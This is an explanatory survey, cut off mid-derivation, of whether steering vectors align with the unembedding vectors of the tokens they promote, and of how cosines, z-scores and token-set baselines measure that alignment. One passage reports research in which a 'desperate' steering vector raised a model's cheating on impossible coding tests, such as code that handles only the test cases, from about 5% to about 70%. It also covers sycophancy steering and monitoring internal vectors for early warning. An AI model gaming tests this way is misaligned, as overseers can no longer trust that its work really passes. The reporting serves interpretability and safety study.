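# Do steering vectors align with the unembedding vectors of the tokens they promote, and what does alignment show about how they work?

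## Steering vectors, unembedding vectors and the question between them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state as it runs, to change what it writes. It can make a chat model more flattering, more cautious or more likely to mention weddings, without changing the model's learned parameters. Unembedding vectors are part of those parameters. Each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary has one, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next.

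A steering vector and an unembedding vector have the same number of entries, so we can check whether a steering vector points in the same direction as the unembedding vectors of the words it makes more likely. Often it does, at least roughly. This match alone doesn't establish that the steering works by promoting those words directly, though in a given case it may. General theory is not much help yet either. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) calls it unclear precisely why steering works.

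### How a model arrives at the next word

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. For example, the largest version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents each position in the text by a vector of 1,600 numbers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) goes through this model step by step.

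Give it the prompt "I hate you because". The model first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, for each token. The layers then work on these vectors one after another. No layer replaces the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it on:

h_next = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector at one position, and F is what the layer computes from h and the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

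After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, normalizes it (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by an output matrix. This matrix has one row per token, and the row for token t is that token's unembedding vector, u_t. The dot product of the two is a raw score, the logit:

logit(t) = u_t · norm(h_final)

A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final state, so it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and compute logits, while some other models, such as Llama 3 8B, learn a separate matrix for each.

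Finally, the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens. Adding 1 to a single token's logit therefore multiplies its probability, relative to every other token's, by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. This is why *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steering by the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the opposite one.

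### What a steering vector is

Steering interrupts this process at a chosen layer and changes the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

The steering vector is v, and the number α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the state in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered state.

The usual way to find v is a difference of means. Collect prompts that display some behavior and prompts that display its opposite, record the residual stream at the same layer for all of them, and subtract one average from the other:

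v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and ideally leaves only the behavior. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built such vectors from pairs of prompts that share a question and differ only in the answer. They tested one for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by presenting Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the vector. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar, calories and fat.

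In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering had the strongest effects at layer 13 and the layers next to it. Layer 13 comes before the middle of the network, so more than half of the layers still processed the altered state before the model produced a token.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its output matrix only once, at the end. The *interpreting GPT* post applied it to the residual stream in the middle of the network and found that the resulting predictions often made sense. For the text "GPT-3, an", predictions from intermediate layers of GPT-2 favored "enormous" and "massive". Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. This procedure, called the logit lens, applies the final normalization and then the output matrix to an intermediate state.

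The logit lens could have failed, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and carry out exactly the same computation while leaving its middle states unreadable to the output matrix. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Layers add to the residual stream, so the model can easily keep using the same coordinates throughout. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. The post warns that the lens would miss information that a later layer uses but that does not yet favor any word.

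A steering vector is not a state that the model ever reaches, so it may seem odd to put one under the lens. The justification is that multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition. Leaving normalization aside,

u_t · (h + αv) = u_t · h + α(u_t · v)

The last term is how much steering would shift token t's logit if the vector reached the end of the network unchanged. It does not depend on the prompt, so sorting the vocabulary by u_t · v ranks tokens by how much the vector would promote them in that case. When v is a difference of means, the ranking has a second interpretation, because u_t · v also equals the average lens score of token t on one set of prompts minus its average on the other.

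Normalization makes the equation approximate, because the rescaling depends on all of h + αv, and papers handle this differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) normalizes the vector before applying the output matrix, whereas *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the vector by the matrix directly. Either result is a property of the vector, not a measurement of how word probabilities change during generation.

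### The words near a steering vector

The unembedding vectors nearest a steering vector often belong to words related to what it steers. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) looked up the nearest unembedding vectors for several steering vectors in Llama 3 and GPT-2. One steering vector was for "myopic reward", such as preferring a million dollars today to a billion in a year. At layer 14, its neighbors included words for "short" and "simple". At layer 26, the neighbors of the reversed vector included forms of "wait". The neighbors of GPT-2's toxicity vectors included swear words.

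Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a more recent and somewhat cleaner set of vectors in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.

| Steering vector | Model | Tokens it favors most | Source |
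|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward, layer 14 | Llama 3 8B | simpler, shorter, ikk, imity, -short, smaller | Lee and colleagues |
| Myopic reward reversed, layer 26 | Llama 3 8B | Wait, wait, waits, waiting, Waiting | Lee and colleagues |
| Desperate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Sad | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mour, grief, tears, lonely, crying | Sofroniew and colleagues |
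| Surprise, layer 21 | Gemma 2 9B | wow, trembling, prelude | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* |
| Date-related programming, layer 21 | Qwen3 8B | negotiations, conditions, interests | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* |

Nothing in the last row suggests dates or code. The method that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* proposes gave a vector for the same concept with "=datetime" and "_utc" at the top of its list, so the list depends on how the vector is built as well as on the concept. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations*, the vector for cautious behavior favored words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for the other tasks were not readable.

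These are mostly chosen examples, and people are good at seeing themes in short lists. The next section covers the baselines needed to judge whether a match is close enough to be meaningful. The good matches may also simply reflect the text used to make the vector. In a story about a grieving character, the next word is quite often about grief, and the residual stream has to carry that prediction. Averaging over many such stories puts the prediction in the vector, which would then lie near "grief" and "tears" regardless of its effect when added to a different prompt.

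### Two readings

The word-boosting reading holds that a steering vector raises the scores of certain words and does nothing else important. Lee and colleagues give the intuition that adding the unembedding vector u_t to the final state makes token t more likely, more or less by definition, and that a shift made earlier may survive to the end because layers only add to the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which steering shifts the logits linearly. It derives that steering reweights each token's probability by a factor exp(αM), where M is a fixed number for each token that depends on the contrasting examples. In that model, the list of reweighted tokens fully describes what steering does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) accordingly requires that the direction give high weight to the target token after projection through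 the output matrix.

The alternative is that the vector changes the input to later layers, and what those layers add in response changes the output. The same vector then has different effects on different prompts, because its effect depends on the hidden state and the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. On this computational reading, the words nearest to v might be a clue to the concept, or they might be irrelevant.

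Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) describe an experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* where the computational reading can be checked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then added a difference of means to the residual stream at that bit, enough to flip its internal value, and left the written text unchanged. An edit that only promoted one answer would have promoted the same answer whatever move came next. But the model's answer changed with the next move. The model applied that move to the flipped value on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

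That edit used essentially the same method as ordinary steering, but ordinary steering may not work the same way. When Shih and colleagues then steered two standard models on language tasks, the vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the model's own change between the two kinds of prompt. Scaled down to that size, the vectors had almost no effect. So evidence against word boosting does not by itself show that the vector recreates a state the model would normally use.

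Word frequencies can't show whether a steering vector boosts words directly or changes what later layers compute, because either could make related words more frequent. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found that a "weddings" vector mainly raised the probability of wedding words, which fits both readings. Another of their tests comes closer to separating them. Adding the difference between GPT-2's internal states for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 made its completions abusive. Adding only the difference between the two words' embeddings at the same layer had at most a very small effect. GPT-2's embedding vectors are also its unembedding vectors, so this second addition directly promotes "Anger" over "Calm". Its small effect counts against word boosting, but less than it seems to, because vectors from the start of the network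 are much shorter than those from layer 20, so the second addition was also weaker.

The answer may also differ between vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that steering a model's last layer boosted particular words, while steering one layer earlier had a more mixed effect.

### What depends on the answer

Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the table's "desperate" vector on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often the model cheated, for instance by writing code that handled only the test cases. The rate rose from about 5% with the vector subtracted to about 70% with it added. In one of the transcripts they show, the steered model cheats in calm, methodical prose with no sign of desperation. A push toward "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" does not obviously explain that. This is only one transcript,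 and the vector may also raise less conspicuous words, such as those that open a line of thought about shortcuts. Still, someone who took the word list as a description of what the vector does would have expected gloomier text, not more cheating.

This difference matters to anyone who wants to control a model. If a vector only boosts words, subtracting it may remove those words from the output without changing the model's decisions. If it changes what later layers compute with, it can alter decisions, including ones that someone steering for tone didn't mean to change, and a filter that looks for telltale words in the output will miss them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, proposes monitoring the internal vectors for early warning of bad behavior. It cautions that training a model not to express emotion may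 leave the underlying representation in place.

The question also matters for explanation, because "this direction represents desperation" and "this direction makes the word *desperate* more likely" are different claims about a model. People cite the same list of tokens as support for both. The answer affects which vectors people try. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* recommends checking a model's output alignment first to decide whether steering is viable. This check saves effort if steering acts through the words a vector favors, but it will reject any vectors that work another way.

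## How alignment is measured: cosines, logit scores and z-scores

Researchers measure a steering vector's output alignment in several ways, and these can give quite different impressions of the same vector. For example, a vector can align with a token's unembedding vector far more than chance would explain, even though almost all of it lies in other directions.

### Cosines and dot products

The most common number is the cosine of the angle between the steering vector v and the unembedding vector u_t of a target token:

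cos(v, u_t) = (v · u_t) / (|v| |u_t|)

The bars stand for length. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) computes the cosine for every token in the vocabulary.

Some vectors have the job of making a model choose one answer over another. Only differences between logits affect probabilities, so it makes sense to compare such a vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors:

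cos(v, u_a − u_b)

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) does this for vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another, with a and b as the first tokens of the two tools' names.

If the target is a theme, such as sadness, a whole set of tokens may qualify. We can then average the unembedding vectors of the k tokens in the set and compare v with the average:

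cos(v, m), where m = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k) / k

The logit lens ranks tokens by the dot product v · u_t, which is the cosine without the division by the two vectors' lengths. The cosine measures how similar the two directions are, while the dot product measures how much v could change the token's logit. Doubling the length of v doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine.

Any steering vector v is the sum of an aligned component, which lies along u_t, and a remainder at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosine between v and u_t is the aligned component's share of the squared length of v.

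### What counts as a large cosine

In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinates so that u_t lies along the first axis, the cosine between u_t and a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and shows that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero.

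Google's small model Gemma 2 2B has a width of d = 2,304, so the cosine between a random direction and an unembedding vector has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 1/48, or about 0.021. Suppose that a steering vector for sadness has a cosine of 0.12 with the unembedding vector of "grief". That is nearly 6 standard deviations above zero, and a random direction would almost never have a cosine that high. But the aligned component accounts for only 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the steering vector's squared length, and the other 98.6% is orthogonal to the "grief" vector.

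A random direction would have about 0.04% of its squared length along "grief", on average. The steering vector has 1.4%, which is some 33 times as much but still a small part of the vector. The z-score also depends on the number of dimensions. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, the same cosine of 0.12 would be almost 11 standard deviations above zero, although the aligned share would still be 1.4%.

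This makes it risky to compare raw cosines across models of different widths. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), for example, measured how strongly models' final states align with a direction for overall word frequency, in models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The alignment fell as models grew, but the added dimensions alone would be expected to lower it somewhat. The paper therefore also measured alignment with 200 random directions in each model. That alignment fell too, but much more slowly, and at 405 billion parameters the word-frequency direction was close to the random level.

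### Choosing the comparison set

A z-score expresses an alignment value in standard deviations of some comparison set:

z = (alignment − mean of the comparison set) / standard deviation of the comparison set

The calculation for "grief" used random directions. Other sets are just as reasonable, but using them answers different questions. The table continues the example. Its first row is calculated from the dimension, and the figures in the other two rows are invented for illustration.

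| Comparison set | Question | Mean and standard deviation | z for a cosine of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, same token | Is the vector closer to "grief" than a direction chosen blindly? | 0 and 0.021 | 5.8 |
| All other tokens, same vector | Does the vector favor "grief" over the rest of the vocabulary? | 0.03 and 0.03 | 3.0 |
| Steering vectors for other concepts, same token | Is the match with "grief" particular to the sadness vector? | 0.10 and 0.02 | 1.0 |

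With these figures, the sadness vector does lean toward "grief", which is one of its higher-scoring tokens. But the vectors for anger and joy lean toward it almost as much, perhaps because the researcher built all of them from stories, and stories contain a lot of grief. Reporting only the 5.8 would suggest a specific link between the sadness vector and "grief" that the last row doesn't support.

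Random directions are a particularly weak baseline, because hidden states don't spread out evenly over all dimensions. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this for a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. It compared the vector with random directions, with random directions within the space spanned by the eight main axes along which hidden states vary, and with vectors built from the real vector's prompt pairs after flipping the sign of each pair at random. The cosines with the real vector had standard deviations of 0.014, 0.34 and 0.58, respectively. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore be 35 standard deviations from zero in the random set, 1.5 in the set from the main axes and 0.9 in the sign-flipped set.

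Those cosines were between steering vectors, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for unembedding vectors, but the reason behind them still applies. If hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, and those directions happen to favor certain words, then almost any vector made from hidden states will look more aligned with those words than random directions do.

Sign-flipped vectors have the opposite fault, because they still contain much of the concept they are supposed to exclude. Flipping the signs of the pair differences at random cancels the concept only partly, and rescaling the result to full length magnifies what is left. Luo and colleagues derive that the cosine between a sign-flipped vector and the real one has a standard deviation of roughly the typical size of one pair's difference along the real vector, divided by the typical length of that difference. This ratio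 doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For the sycophancy vector, the formula predicts 0.61, close to the measured 0.58, and a quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. A low z-score against such vectors is therefore poor evidence that alignment is absent.

Few steering papers report z-scores for alignment with unembedding vectors. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports z-scores for the match between steering vectors made from text and from images, dividing the cosine by 1/√d and using a threshold of two standard deviations. More often, papers report a cosine and the random level without calculating z. The tool-calling paper gives the average absolute cosine for random vectors as 0.011 to 0.015 and reports that its weakest alignment was 4.3 times the largest of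 these averages. That ratio is not a z-score, because the average absolute value of a normally distributed variable with mean zero is only about 0.8 standard deviations. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), which adjusts logits directly, a z-score instead measures how much more often a token occurs in one kind of text than in another.

A large z-score also doesn't guarantee an effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors that make models admit to using hints. In the largest of their three models, three of the four vectors for different hints had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, where random directions gave 0 ± 0.02. But a vector from one dataset worked on the other datasets even though it didn't point in the same direction as their vectors. In a smaller model, vectors from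 different datasets were moderately aligned, although steering did little on most of those datasets. These comparisons were again between steering vectors, but they show the same kind of gap between alignment and effect.

### The best match out of 256,000

A z of nearly 6 is impressive for a token that someone named in advance. It means less for the token at the top of a sorted list. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens, and the highest of that many random scores will be high whatever the vector is. If the scores are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the expected maximum is a little below √(2 ln N), where N is the number of tokens:

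√(2 ln 256,000) ≈ 5.0, and a standard correction brings this down to about 4.5

In 2,304 dimensions, a z-score of 4.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09. A meaningless vector would typically have a cosine that high with the unembedding vector of some token in the vocabulary. A researcher who noticed that token and computed its z-score against random directions would get odds of about 1 in 300,000, even though the match was due to chance.

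*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) summarizes each steering vector by its largest cosine with any row of the output matrix. This is a good statistic, but its natural baseline is the largest cosine that a random vector of the same width has with any row of the same matrix, rather than zero.

The figure of 4.5 is only a rough guide. Many tokens are near-copies of each other ("grief", "Grief", " grief"), so the vocabulary gives fewer than 256,000 independent scores, which lowers the maximum. Real score distributions also often have more extreme values than a normal curve, which raises it. Running a few hundred comparison vectors through the model's output matrix gives a more reliable estimate than the formula.

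### Ten related words are not ten pieces of evidence

Near-copies cause a bigger problem when a researcher scores a set of tokens, because their scores are not independent. Suppose ten sadness words each have a z of 1.5 against random directions, which is unremarkable for a single word. The ten together look convincing because, if the scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 1/√10, and the combined z would be 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7.

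They are not independent. For a random steering direction, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their unembedding vectors, and words with similar meanings often have similar unembedding vectors. With k tokens and an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average score is

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

and the naive z is too large by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For ten tokens and an average correlation of 0.5, that is √5.5, or about 2.3. The combined z drops from 4.7 to 2.0.

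An easy way to avoid this problem is to scale the ten unembedding vectors to equal length, average them into a single vector m, and take the cosine between v and m. Because m is one direction, this cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d for a random v, however closely the words are related. For comparison, it is better to keep the ten words and change the steering vector than to use random sets of ten tokens. Random tokens have little to do with each other, so their average cosine with v varies less than that of related words, and the problem remains.

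### Choices that move the result

Adding the same vector c to every row of the output matrix adds c · h to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines with individual rows change. If the rows share a large common part, a steering vector that points along it will look aligned with every token in the vocabulary, even though it favors none of them. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector from each row, called centering, removes the common part. Taking the difference between two rows also removes it.

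Ranking tokens by dot product puts those with long unembedding vectors at both ends of the list, because even a random vector gives them more extreme scores. This is right for predicting logits, since the logits of these tokens do change more, but it makes a theme harder to find in the list. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) looked for the tokens that best represent an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions). They centered the unembedding vectors and then scaled them to length 1. They found that scaling gave less weight to tokens that were hard to interpret. Centering first preserved statistical properties related to how likely the model is to produce each token.

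The final normalization includes learned weights that are easy to forget. In many recent models it divides the final state by its root-mean-square size, rms(h), and then multiplies each entry by its own weight. Writing g for the list of weights and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

logit(t) = u_t · (g ⊙ h) / rms(h) = (g ⊙ u_t) · h / rms(h)

The logit of token t therefore depends on the dot product of the residual stream with g ⊙ u_t, so comparing v with the raw row u_t can give a different result. The raw rows are also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling the first entry of g and halving the first entry of every row would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The tool-calling paper multiplies g into the rows before taking cosines.

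*SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to recognize AI-written text, applies the model's full final normalization to the steering vector and then multiplies the result by the output matrix. In the older model it studies, normalization also adds a fixed bias vector. This bias adds a constant to each token's score that doesn't depend on the steering vector, so it moves the same tokens up every list. As a result, the list for −v is not exactly the reverse of the list for v. The paper warns that lists from a single layer are noisy, and that tokens that appear at only one layer are probably artifacts.

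The choice of tokens probably leaves the most room for error. *Bias-Only Adaptation* trained steering vectors on math problems, took the 50 tokens closest to each vector and used OpenAI's o3 model to sort them into topics. At layer 17 the tokens were about checking steps and validating results, which suits the task. At layer 2 they were programming terms, which the paper calls surprising but explains by parallels between code and formal mathematics. That explanation may be right, but almost any list of tokens could probably be explained in a similar way.

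*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* used a narrower test for vectors that make a model riskier or more cautious. A person judged whether each of the top ten tokens at each of layers 20 to 29 was related to risk or safety. Fixing the topic beforehand leaves the judge much less room for interpretation. Mixing in lists from unrelated vectors, without telling the judge which are which, would reduce it further. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) needs no such judgment because its vectors steer a model toward tasks with known answers. It counts how many of the top 50 tokens are correct outputs.

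Most measures use only the first token of a name or phrase. Two tools called "get_weather" and "get_time" may both begin with the token "get". The difference between the unembedding vectors of their first tokens is then zero, so any cosine with it is undefined. The tool-calling paper excludes such pairs. Even when the first tokens differ, a token such as "un" gives very little information about the word it begins.

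### Scoring whole sets of tokens

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024) handles sets more systematically. The post studies sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's hidden states down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features it studies are from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, so the same methods work for a steering vector.

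Multiplying a feature by the output matrix gives a score for every token, which the post calls the feature's logit weight distribution. Typically it looks like a bell curve with some outliers, and the outliers are often related words. Three statistics describe the shape:

- Standard deviation measures the spread, or how strongly the feature distinguishes between tokens at all.
- Skewness measures lopsidedness. It is positive when the long tail consists of promoted tokens and negative when it consists of suppressed ones.
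- Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and higher values mean more outliers.

Features with a small spread and high kurtosis tend to promote a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets. Features with high skewness and a moderate spread often promote a recognizable class of tokens, such as digits or one form of verb. The post calls these prediction features. It also describes partition features, which have a large spread and low kurtosis. They promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

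These shapes affect how to read a z-score. When kurtosis is high, z-scores of 5 or 6 can be fairly common across the vocabulary, and converting them to probabilities with a normal curve exaggerates how rare they are. A partition-like vector raises the score of " grief" just because it promotes every token with a leading space. Comparing " grief" only with other lowercase tokens that start with a space would show this.

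To test for a whole class of words, the post borrows a method that biologists use to test whether a set of genes is unusually active. The post's version, token set enrichment analysis, starts with sets of tokens fixed in advance and keeps a running sum over the sorted tokens for each feature. In the usual form of this method, the sum goes up at each token in the set and down at each token outside it. The sum stays near zero if the set's members are spread evenly, but moves far from zero if they are concentrated toward one end. The enrichment score reflects how far the sum moves from zero.

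The token sets tested in the post ranged from 33,135 tokens that start with a space to 216 past-tense verbs, and included common first names. The test was sometimes more informative than a list of top tokens. For example, one feature's top tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters, but its enrichment score suggested that it promoted all-capitals tokens in general, and the full distribution supported this broader interpretation.

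Other cases show how much the scores depend on the token sets. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which proves little because the two sets overlap heavily. The highest score was for verbs ending in "-ing", but the automatic tagger had also counted "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs in that set. Another feature scored highly for boys' names, but closer inspection showed that it wasn't a name feature. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words related to women, and often responded to punctuation after "he" or "his".

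The post doesn't calculate p-values, on the grounds that so much rigor would be premature. To get them for a steering vector, one could compare its enrichment score for a set of tokens with the scores of many other steering vectors for the same set, which keeps the relations between words intact. Shuffling the tokens would instead treat related words as independent, repeating the mistake with the ten sadness words. The post also stresses that a feature's effect is not limited to its direct contribution to the logits, and refining the statistics on that contribution would still leave out the rest of the effect.

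### Why the ordinary cosine is only one choice

A cosine depends on the lengths of both vectors, and the training objective does not determine what those lengths should be. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this by changing every unembedding vector and every final state together:

u_t → A u_t + c and h → A^(−T) h

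Here A is any invertible matrix, A^(−T) is the inverse of its transpose, and c is a fixed vector. The matrices cancel in every dot product, and c adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities don't change. The training loss depends only on those probabilities.

A steering vector transforms in the same way as the hidden states, and its cosines with the unembedding vectors are not preserved. For example, the steering vector u = (1, 0) and the unembedding vector v = (1, 1) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. If A stretches the first axis of the hidden states by a factor of 10, u becomes (10, 0) and v becomes (0.1, 1). The dot product is still 1, but the cosine falls to 0.10.

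One of the z-scores passes this test. Write ū for the mean unembedding vector and Σ for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how they vary along each direction and together. The z-score of a token's dot product, with the whole vocabulary as the comparison set, is

z_t = (u_t − ū) · v / √(vᵀ Σ v)

Substituting the changed vectors leaves the numerator and denominator of this fraction unchanged. That is a good reason to report it, along with a comparison to other steering vectors. A z-score against random directions can change, because the distribution of random directions depends on the coordinates.

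Park and colleagues look for a better way of measuring angles. They start from the idea that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as male or female and English or French, should be at right angles. They also assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept says little about the other. These assumptions don't lead to a unique answer, but the simplest one that fits, which they call a causal inner product, replaces the ordinary dot product between two unembedding directions a and b with

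⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

This gives less weight to directions in which the unembedding vectors vary a lot. The same matrix converts the unembedding direction for a concept, such as "queen" minus "king", into the vector that should steer the concept and nothing else:

steering direction = Σ⁻¹ (unembedding direction)

So the right steering vector must have a positive dot product with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. But even in this idealized theory it does not point along that difference, and the ordinary cosine between them can be small. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence against a vector, even if we only care whether it promotes the right word.

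The results in Llama 2 mostly fit the theory. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs that differ in the concept aligned with a common direction better than random pairs did. Adding the converted male-to-female direction to the final state after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king". No layers follow the final state, so this shows only a direct effect.

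It is less clear whether the new inner product reveals anything about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a later experiment of the same kind with nonsense categories, one of which contained a toaster, a penguin and a submarine, and these were also nearly at right angles. So were joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites, and concepts in a random, untrained output matrix. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and rescaling by Σ pushes the unembedding vectors further apart. Near-right angles under this inner product are therefore not evidence that it captures real concepts.

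*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the particular axes of Σ matter when carrying concept directions from one language to another. It compared the real Σ with matrices that had the same variances along random axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real Σ beat a simpler method 50.3% of the time, and the random-axis matrices beat that method 51.0% of the time. The axes of Σ therefore made no measurable contribution to this task.

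Their other result bears more directly on alignment. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary a lot, while differences of means from the residual stream lay mostly in directions where they vary little. That would keep ordinary cosines between the two low, even when both represent the same concept. It is also consistent with the conversion by Σ⁻¹, which shifts weight toward the low-variance directions. The effect is modest, though. Random directions also show some of it, and the difference-of-means vectors showed it more strongly than random ones in 13 of the 17 models.

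### Why the two kinds of direction match at all

Ordinary cosines are often clearly above zero, which needs explaining if training leaves the coordinates free. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step during training.

Let a be the difference between the final states for two contexts, one about a queen and one about a king, and let b be the difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king". To make the wrong word very unlikely in each context, training has to make a · b large. In simplified form, it minimizes exp(−a · b). Each step of size η then makes these changes:

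a → a + s b and b → b + s a, where s = η exp(−a · b)

Each vector moves toward the other. Adding and subtracting the two lines shows that every step multiplies a + b by 1 + s and a − b by 1 − s. The sum grows, the difference shrinks, and the cosine between a and b approaches 1. Gradient descent therefore moves toward an aligned pair, even though many other pairs of vectors would give the same large dot product.

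The proof covers a simplified part of training and assumes that the vectors start at right angles and equal in length. In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues got average cosines between 0.97 and 0.99. In Llama 2, they averaged the differences between final states for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, and compared the result with unembedding directions for 27 concepts. The cosine was higher for the matching concept than for unrelated ones, but well below those in the simulations. So a difference of means taken from final states can match certain words because its prompts made those words likely to come next, whatever effect it has as a steering vector.

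*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues against treating steering vectors and unembedding vectors as interchangeable merely because both are lists of d numbers. A steering vector is a displacement of the hidden state, while an unembedding vector is a linear function that maps the hidden state to a token's logit, so the two transform differently under a change of coordinates. Their dot product needs no further assumption, but a cosine between them requires choosing how to measure angles, and a result that depends on this choice reflects both the model and the choice.

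In practice, the choice is narrower than the softmax argument suggests. A network's normalization steps divide by the ordinary length of the residual stream. Rotation preserves that length but stretching doesn't, so the residual stream can't be stretched arbitrarily without changing the model's behavior. Yao and colleagues accept cosines as meaningful when the only allowed changes of coordinates are rotations and uniform scaling. The ordinary cosine is a defensible measure, though not the only one, if the unembedding rows are centered and the normalization weights are multiplied in.

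A harder problem is that most steering happens long before the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that Park's and Jiang's theories both define the model by its final state and its unembedding vectors, so their results hold only for the last layer. Comparing a vector from layer 13 with the unembedding matrix assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 13 as it does at the last layer, and that the layers in between don't change it.

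## What alignment implies about cause

The layers after the steered one can pass a steering vector along, respond to it or cancel it. Algebra can separate the vector's direct contribution to a token's logit from the contribution of the later layers' responses. Output alignment measures only the direct contribution.

### Two routes to a logit

Suppose we add αv to the residual stream after layer ℓ, at the position where the model is predicting the next token. Later layers only add to the stream, so αv is still one of the terms in the sum at the end. But those layers also receive a different input, so they write something different. If Δ is the total change in what they write, the final state becomes

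h_final + αv + Δ

To get from here to logits, write w_t = g ⊙ u_t for the unembedding vector of token t with the normalization weights multiplied in. Let r and r′ be the root-mean-square size of the final state without and with steering. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

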